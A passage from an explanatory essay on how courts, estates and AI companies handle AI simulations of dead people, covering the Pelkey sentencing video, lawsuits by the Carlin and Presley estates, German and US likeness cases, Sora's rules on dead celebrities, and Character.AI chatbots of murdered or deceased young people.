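The ruling still allows video at sentencing hearings, and the judges said the real footage of Pelkey in this video was permissible. Wales could also read the script aloud herself, as she says she is prepared to do. The court's objection wouldn't apply then, because everyone would hear a sister describing what she thinks her brother would have said.

The ruling doesn't clearly settle whether it would be acceptable for the family to clone Pelkey's voice to read text he really wrote. The words would be his own, so the court's main reason for calling the video unreliable would not apply. But he would still appear to be addressing them to the man who killed him, at a hearing he never knew about, in a tone that software chose. The ruling also doesn't settle what should happen if an avatar begs for leniency and the judge grants it, since the defendant would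 be unlikely to appeal.

Because the court published its opinion, Arizona's trial judges have to follow it, while judges in other states may choose whether to. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no report of a further appeal to Arizona's Supreme Court and no date for the new sentencing, which Lang is due to conduct.

The family says it respects the ruling. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," Wales said. But she disputes that the video was too moving. She says nobody leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful, and thinks families should have every opportunity to convey a life of 37 years in a two-hour hearing. She stresses that no jury saw the video, since the family made it only after the guilty verdict. She also compares AI with photography, which American courts took about 15 years and several landmark cases to accept.

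The comparison with photography is good, but it doesn't obviously help her, because a witness who stood at a street corner can confirm that a photograph shows it accurately, while no witness can confirm that Pelkey would have told his killer they might have been friends. Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who appeared on a panel with Wales in October 2026, made a similar point about scripting the dead: "Nobody is ever completely predictable." Wales's caution about forgiveness suggests that she partly agrees.

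### Carlin's estate settles and Presley's sues

The appeal judges were protecting Horcasitas, so they didn't have to decide whether the video wronged Pelkey or whether his sister had any right to make it. Lawsuits by estates come closer to raising those questions, but an estate that gets what it wants has little reason to wait for a ruling.

In January 2024 a comedy podcast called Dudesy released *I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up in the voice of George Carlin, who had died in 2008. A voice at the start said it was an AI's impersonation of Carlin, based on listening to his material. Carlin's estate sued the podcast's makers, including its hosts Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, in federal court in California, alleging that they had infringed the copyright in his routines and violated his right of publicity. A spokeswoman for Sasso then said that the AI author was a fictional character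 and that Kultgen had written the whole script.

The parties settled in April 2024. The podcast's makers agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice, image or likeness again without the estate's approval. Neither side disclosed whether any money was paid. The estate got nearly everything an injunction could have given it, but the settlement binds only the people who signed it. No judge decided whether the opening disclaimer made any difference, or whether comedians are as free to imitate Carlin with software as with their own voices.

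Presley's estate has made much larger demands. On 6 November 2026, it and other holders of Presley's rights sued Suno, a company whose AI generates songs on request, in the federal court for Northern California. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that they are suing under Tennessee's ELVIS Act and copyright law. They submitted nearly 50 recordings that they say infringe their copyrights and Presley's likeness. They want damages, a court order to stop the alleged infringement, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets.

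Suno says it doesn't allow prompts that name specific artists or songs, and that it screens the audio and lyrics users upload. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a filter that blocks Presley's name might still allow a request for a deep-voiced Memphis singer of the 1950s. The suit is at its earliest stage, and the claims in the complaint are still only allegations.

If the case reaches a decision, the court may have to say how the ELVIS Act applies to a general-purpose tool. Suno's primary purpose is presumably not to reproduce one man's voice, so the estate may do better by arguing that the company itself made that voice available to the public. The copyright claims concern recordings and songs, so the estate could win on those without establishing anything about imitating the dead. The estate could also settle, as Warner Music did in 2025 to end its own lawsuit against Suno.

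### Dignity, money and time in older cases

German judges considered how people may portray the dead long before voice cloning existed. Klaus Mann's 1936 novel *Mephisto* follows an actor who befriends powerful Nazis to advance his career. Readers recognised the actor as Gustaf Gründgens, who had run a leading Berlin theatre under the Nazis and had once been Mann's brother-in-law. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop a West German publisher from issuing the book, and a Hamburg court banned it.

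The publisher took the case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 1971. It held that the constitutional right to develop one's personality belongs only to the living, but that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death and weakens as memories of the person fade. The judges split three to three on whether the ban went too far, so it stood, despite Mann's note that his characters were types, not portraits. In 1981 another publisher released the book anyway, and it became a bestseller.

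This ruling comes closer than any of the American cases to accepting that the dead have claims of their own. Gründgens's son could sue whether or not the book cost him any money. But the even split shows how hard it is to weigh such a claim against the freedom to write fiction, and German courts have since been more willing to assume that readers can recognise a novel as fiction. That assumption would not protect a griefbot that presents its words as the real person's.

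The producer of a musical about Marlene Dietrich licensed her name for a special model of car and sold merchandise with her picture. Dietrich's daughter and heir, Maria Riva, sued. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial side of a person's rights passes to the heirs, who can claim damages. On the same day, in a dispute over an advertisement that restaged a famous scene from *The Blue Angel*, the court accepted that a look-alike can count as a person's image. That reasoning would presumably cover a digital double.

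The German court required heirs to use these rights in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes, a condition that most American publicity statutes lack. If Dietrich would have hated a talking avatar, her heir would not be entitled to license one. But the heir is usually the person who enforces the right, so there may be nobody to complain when the heir breaks the condition. In 2006 the same court limited the commercial protection to ten years after death, though protection of dignity can last longer.

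American judges have also had to set a time limit. In 2009 General Motors ran a magazine advertisement that put Albert Einstein's head on a muscular, shirtless body to promote a sport utility vehicle. Einstein had died in New Jersey in 1955 and left his literary estate to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which sued. New Jersey had no statute on publicity rights after death, so a federal judge in California had to predict what its courts would do. In *Hebrew University v. General Motors* (2012), he decided that they would protect the right for at most 50 years after death, so it had expired before the advertisement appeared. He thought Einstein's persona should by then be freely available, "even in tasteless ads".

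The parties later settled, and the court reportedly vacated the ruling as part of the settlement. The ruling was already weak authority for anyone building an Einstein chatbot, because it was one trial judge's prediction about another state's law. Its reasoning is still useful, because a right that never expired would let a university charge for jokes about a man whom nobody alive remembers. It doesn't help with false testimony, because the advertisement put Einstein's face on a silly picture and could not have misled any reader about what he believed.

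Britain's main case concerned a contract. For *Rogue One* (2016), Lucasfilm put a digital likeness of Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, over another actor's performance. It had paid for his estate's permission. But a small film company, Tyburn, claimed that Cushing had agreed in 1993 not to let anyone re-create him with special effects without Tyburn's consent. It argued that Lucasfilm had unjustly enriched itself at Tyburn's expense. A High Court judge allowed the claim to continue in 2024, but the Court of Appeal reportedly dismissed it in December 2025.

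English law has no general right of publicity, so Cushing's estate would have struggled to stop the film if it had objected. The estate agreed to the film, so no judge had to consider the question. If Tyburn's account of the contract is right, Cushing was far-sighted, since hardly any actors were thinking about digital re-creation in 1993. But the veto belonged to Tyburn, which wanted to use his likeness itself, and the dispute it started was about who should have been paid.

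### Griefbots and text-only personas

There seems to be no ruling anywhere on a private griefbot, or on a historical-figure chatbot that produces only text. This doesn't mean that courts have approved of them, because a case needs someone who knows about the simulation, objects to it and has a legal right to sue. Usually only the user knows what a private griefbot said, and the user wanted to hear it. Many critics and descendants of Jefferson might object to a chatbot of him, but none of them controls a right that he left behind.

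Courts have dealt even less with words that a model composed. Wales wrote Pelkey's lines, and Kultgen reportedly wrote Carlin's, so in both cases a human could explain what the words meant and take responsibility for them. If Wales had asked a chatbot what her brother would say, the video would presumably have been even less reliable, because nobody who knew him would have chosen the words. Suno's model does generate its songs, but Presley's estate is complaining about a voice and about copyright. None of these cases establishes how a court should treat a memory that a griefbot invents without anyone intending it to.

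The Arizona reasoning could still matter outside criminal courts. If two sisters disagreed about whether their mother wanted to sell the family house, one might present a chatbot, trained on the mother's emails, that says she did. A judge could read the emails. The chatbot's answer would add only a guess about what they imply, in a voice that makes it sound like a memory, so a court that followed *Horcasitas* would have good reason to exclude it.

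A text-only persona of someone who died recently would probably be hardest to defend in Germany. Most of the American disputes depended on a recording, a face or a product. The novel *Mephisto* was only text and never used Gründgens's name, but his son needed only a few years to have it banned.

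## What rules have AI companies set?

Most relatives who object to a simulation never go to court. They can complain to the company that hosts it, which can take it down the same day under its own rules. But the company can change those rules at any time.

### Dead celebrities on Sora

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes realistic ten-second videos, along with an invitation-only app for sharing them. To appear in other people's videos, users recorded their face and voice and chose who could use them. OpenAI banned videos of living public figures who hadn't agreed to appear, but allowed videos of dead ones.

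Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police (Michigan Public, *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, 2025). Other videos showed the rapper Tupac Shakur alive in Cuba and the naturalist Steve Irwin stabbing the stingray that killed him (Fortune, 2025).

On 7 October, Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. "It's NOT what he'd want," she wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice agreed the same day. George Carlin's daughter was getting emails every day about new AI videos of him. His estate's settlement with the Dudesy podcast did not prevent these videos.

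OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It said the estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likenesses, but didn't define "recently". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* points out that Williams died in 2014 and King in 1968.

At the request of King's estate, OpenAI paused videos of him on 16 October. Its statement no longer limited the offer to the recently dead, and said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likenesses (No Film School, *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints*). But estates still had to ask, and *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) notes that it was unclear whether they would have to do so case by case. A few days later,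 OpenAI made a stronger promise to living performers, tightening its safeguards against copying a voice or likeness without express consent, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

### Opting out and asking first

A company with an opt-out rule can use a dead person's likeness until the estate objects, while one with an opt-in rule must get permission first. ElevenLabs, which makes AI speech models, took the opt-in approach in 2024 when it licensed the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean and other dead actors from their estates to read books aloud in its app.

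The two rules differ most when nobody responds. Under an opt-out, the family has to discover the videos, find out whom to contact and show that it represents the dead person. By then, strangers may have copied the videos to other sites. If the dead person has no estate, there may be nobody who can opt out.

Because Sora combined the two rules, an actor who never agreed to appear in it was protected while he was alive. Once he died and could no longer object, users could depict him until his estate asked OpenAI to stop them.

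The main argument for an opt-out is that requiring prior permission gives heirs too much power over how other people portray history. Ava DuVernay had to write new speeches for King in her film *Selma* (2014) because his estate had already licensed the real ones to another studio. That was a matter of copyright, but an estate that controlled every use of King's face could obstruct a satire or a school project in the same way. This is a good reason to exempt satire and education, but a poor reason to allow everything by default. Bernice King said many of the videos of her father were "foolishness" and never amounted to free speech.

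### What became of Sora

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) doesn't mention the dead or their estates. It says OpenAI takes measures to block depictions of public figures unless they have signed up. Users could animate a photograph of a friend or relative after attesting that the people in it had consented. Taken literally, this meant a man couldn't honestly animate a photograph of his late mother unless she had agreed before she died.

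The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products, so it wasn't a response to the families. The app and website closed on 26 April. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, developers' access was due to end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it wouldn't offer video generation in ChatGPT.

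The opt-out therefore ended when Sora did, and OpenAI seems never to have announced whether it lifted its pause on depictions of King. The company promised to permanently delete users' Sora data, but it can't delete copies that people posted elsewhere.

### Jennifer Ann Crecente

King's estate had lawyers and the attention of the press. The family of a private person may have neither.

In February 2006, Jennifer Ann Crecente's ex-boyfriend shot and killed her in Austin, Texas, when she was 18. Her father, Drew, founded a nonprofit in her name to prevent violence in teenage relationships and set up a Google alert for mentions of her. On 2 October 2024, the alert led him to Character.AI, a website where users create chatbots and share them publicly.

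A user Crecente didn't recognise had made a chatbot with Jennifer's full name and yearbook photo, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). Its profile described her as a video game journalist. Crecente thought an AI might have written the profile and confused her with his brother Brian, who founded the gaming site Kotaku. But he said the errors didn't matter. He was distressed that a company was hosting a chatbot of his murdered daughter and might be making money from it.

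Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024) reports that people had already held at least 69 chats with the chatbot, which was on Character.AI. The girl's father, Drew Crecente, used the customer support form to ask the company to remove the chatbot, keep its records of who had made it, and prevent anyone from making another. He got an automated reply with a case number. His brother Brian then complained on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers. An hour and a half later, Character.AI replied to Brian that it had removed the chatbot for breaking its rules on impersonation. Drew told Business Insider that the company still hadn't contacted him, and that other families might not have "a brother who has a background as a journalist."

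Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Business Insider that the Jennifer chatbot was "not quite impersonation", because it seemed clear to users that they were talking to an AI. Character.AI's terms forbid impersonating any person, and the company applied them to a dead woman even though the chatbot probably fooled nobody. If another company forbids only impersonation that misleads people, its rules may permit a chatbot like Jennifer's.

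### OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and *Service terms* (2026), updated a week earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The dead | Silent | Silent |
| Who can authorise a simulation | The person whose voice or likeness it is; the user also needs "all necessary rights" | Silent |
| Whether an estate can object | Silent | Silent |
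| Labels | Required for speech from its tool for designing voices; silent on text personas | Public chatbots must disclose that they are AI, at least in the interface or at the start of each session |
| Speaking as a real person | No impersonation; no use of a likeness without consent if it "could confuse authenticity" | No impersonation that misleads people; clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are allowed |

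These documents don't mention the dead, so it is hard to tell how some of the rules apply to them. OpenAI's service terms forbid using its image and video features to reproduce the likeness of "any person" without express consent. If "any person" includes the dead, nobody may use those features to animate a portrait of Thomas Jefferson, who never consented. If it means only the living, the rule stops protecting people when they die. An estate may be able to grant the necessary rights, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether the estate's agreement would count as the dead person's consent.

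The granddaughter who pastes her grandfather's forty messages into a chatbot is probably within both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. OpenAI lists impersonation alongside deceit, fraud and scams, and she isn't deceiving anyone. A text persona also doesn't obviously reproduce a likeness. If she sent her cousins a message the chatbot wrote and claimed her grandfather had written it before he died, she would clearly break Anthropic's rule against impersonating people to falsely attribute content to them, and presumably OpenAI's rule too.

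OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it told developers that a product simulating another person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label, with an exception for chatbots of historical public figures. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* still describes a rule like this as current, but OpenAI's November 2026 policies don't contain it. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI forbade impersonating an individual, "living or dead", in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. That rule wouldn't have helped Crecente, because the chatbot of his daughter had an AI label.

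Some general rules may restrict simulations of the dead by accident. OpenAI, for example, forbids using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Joaquin Oliver's parents would presumably have broken that rule if they had used those tools for their phone calls to Congress, even with AI versions of their own voices instead of his.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave rather than what its users may do. Under the October 2025 version, models should follow instructions from users and developers unless a request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). A request to speak as someone's late mother is therefore acceptable unless it falls into one of those categories.

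### Griefbot services

Companies that specialise in griefbots could have more precise rules, since they know their customers want to simulate someone who has died or soon will. In practice, they differ widely in whom they ask and what happens at the end.

HereAfter and Eternos got the donor's agreement as part of making the product, which is more reliable than asking a customer to tick a box. Project December let customers start without the donor's agreement. Michael Bommer's wife could decide whether to delete his simulation, but HereAfter's customers had to ask for their recordings when the company closed. Sora, an entertainment app, made this slightly easier by letting users export their videos from a web page.

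### The conditions for an ethical "digital ghost"

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* sets out conditions for an ethically acceptable simulation of a dead person. They are much stricter than the rules set by companies that make general-purpose AI.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest company rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intent before death | The person made an informed decision to have a simulation | OpenAI's requirement of consent for voices and likenesses |
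| Mutual consent | The person and the users all agree | None for users |
| Limited data use | Only material given with consent, and no scraping | General privacy rules at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Disclosure | Unmistakable signals, both on screen and in conversation | Anthropic's notice that a chatbot is an AI |
| Restricted purposes | Remembrance or grief support, without commercial exploitation, political persuasion or use as legal testimony | OpenAI's ban on political campaigning |
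| Stewardship | Heirs or the estate can revise, pause or retire the simulation | Sora's opt-out, which no longer exists |
| Minimal agency | The system doesn't create new memories or develop beyond limits the person set | None |

Even the closest rules fall well short of what the paper recommends. Sora's opt-out let an estate block a likeness, but not correct one video and leave the rest. Anthropic's notice can appear once, in the interface, whereas the paper also recommends reminders during the conversation.

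Requiring people to have chosen before death to be simulated would exclude almost everyone who died before the technology existed. King's estate could approve a respectful video of him, but that wouldn't meet the condition because he never made the choice himself. The condition makes sense for a private griefbot, since a company can ask living customers what they want. It is much harder to justify for a museum's chatbot of van Gogh, which the paper's preference for private use would exclude anyway.

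Minimal agency may be the hardest condition to meet. The paper proposes that these systems preserve material from the person's life and not generate more. HereAfter's recordings would qualify, but any chatbot that might invent details such as a church hall or a scarf would not. The condition would prevent both the false memories that worry Helena Ward and most of the conversations that users say comforted them. A less strict version could let a system write new sentences but not invent events.

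The paper also argues that courtrooms should exclude simulations like Christopher Pelkey's video because dying might have changed how he saw the world, and no data about him could include that experience. This seems right, but it applies outside courtrooms too. For example, a griefbot that tells a widow her husband is at peace is describing something that none of his messages could have recorded.

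### Do companies enforce their rules?

Character.AI says it looks for violations itself and uses blocklists to stop people from creating forbidden characters, but families and their lawyers have found several of the worst cases. The month Crecente found the chatbot of his daughter, the BBC reported that the site also had chatbots of two dead British teenagers: Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers had murdered, and Molly Russell, who had killed herself after viewing material about suicide online.

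Five months later, Megan Garcia's lawyers found several chatbots of her son, Sewell Setzer III, with a simple search of the Character.AI app. Setzer killed himself in 2024, at age 14, after talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and Garcia was suing the company over his death. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reports that the chatbots' profiles used his picture and sent automated messages such as "help me". The lawyers said one offered calls in an imitation of his voice. Character.AI removed the chatbots and said it was adding to its blocklist.

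The company told Nolan that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, so its staff can't examine each one closely. A blocklist works poorly for most private people, because the company doesn't know their names and many living people may share those names. But neither excuse works well for Setzer, because Character.AI had known his full name since at least October 2024, when his mother sued, and could have blocked it then. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, had already criticised the company for waiting to act on Jennifer's chatbot until "somebody who's been hurt by that" complained.

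Meta has had similar trouble enforcing its rules. In August 2025, Reuters found chatbots of living celebrities, including Taylor Swift, on Meta's platforms. Meta allowed such chatbots only if they were labelled as parodies, but some had no label. A company that misses unlabelled chatbots of celebrities is unlikely to notice one of a private person who has died.

A company that supplies a model can also act against the developers who use it. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* describes how OpenAI cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 after the story of Joshua Barbeau and Jessica, citing concerns about bots that imitate real people without explicit consent. Project December switched to its own models and kept offering simulations of the dead. OpenAI could enforce its rule only while the developer needed its model. Developers now have many more models to choose from, including some they can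 download and run themselves.

Companies don't seem to publish figures on how many simulations of dead people they remove, so outsiders can't tell how many they miss. The known cases are mostly ones that outsiders could find. Drew Crecente learned of a chatbot imitating his daughter because its profile was public and Google had indexed it. If the user who made it had kept it private, Crecente would probably never have known about it.
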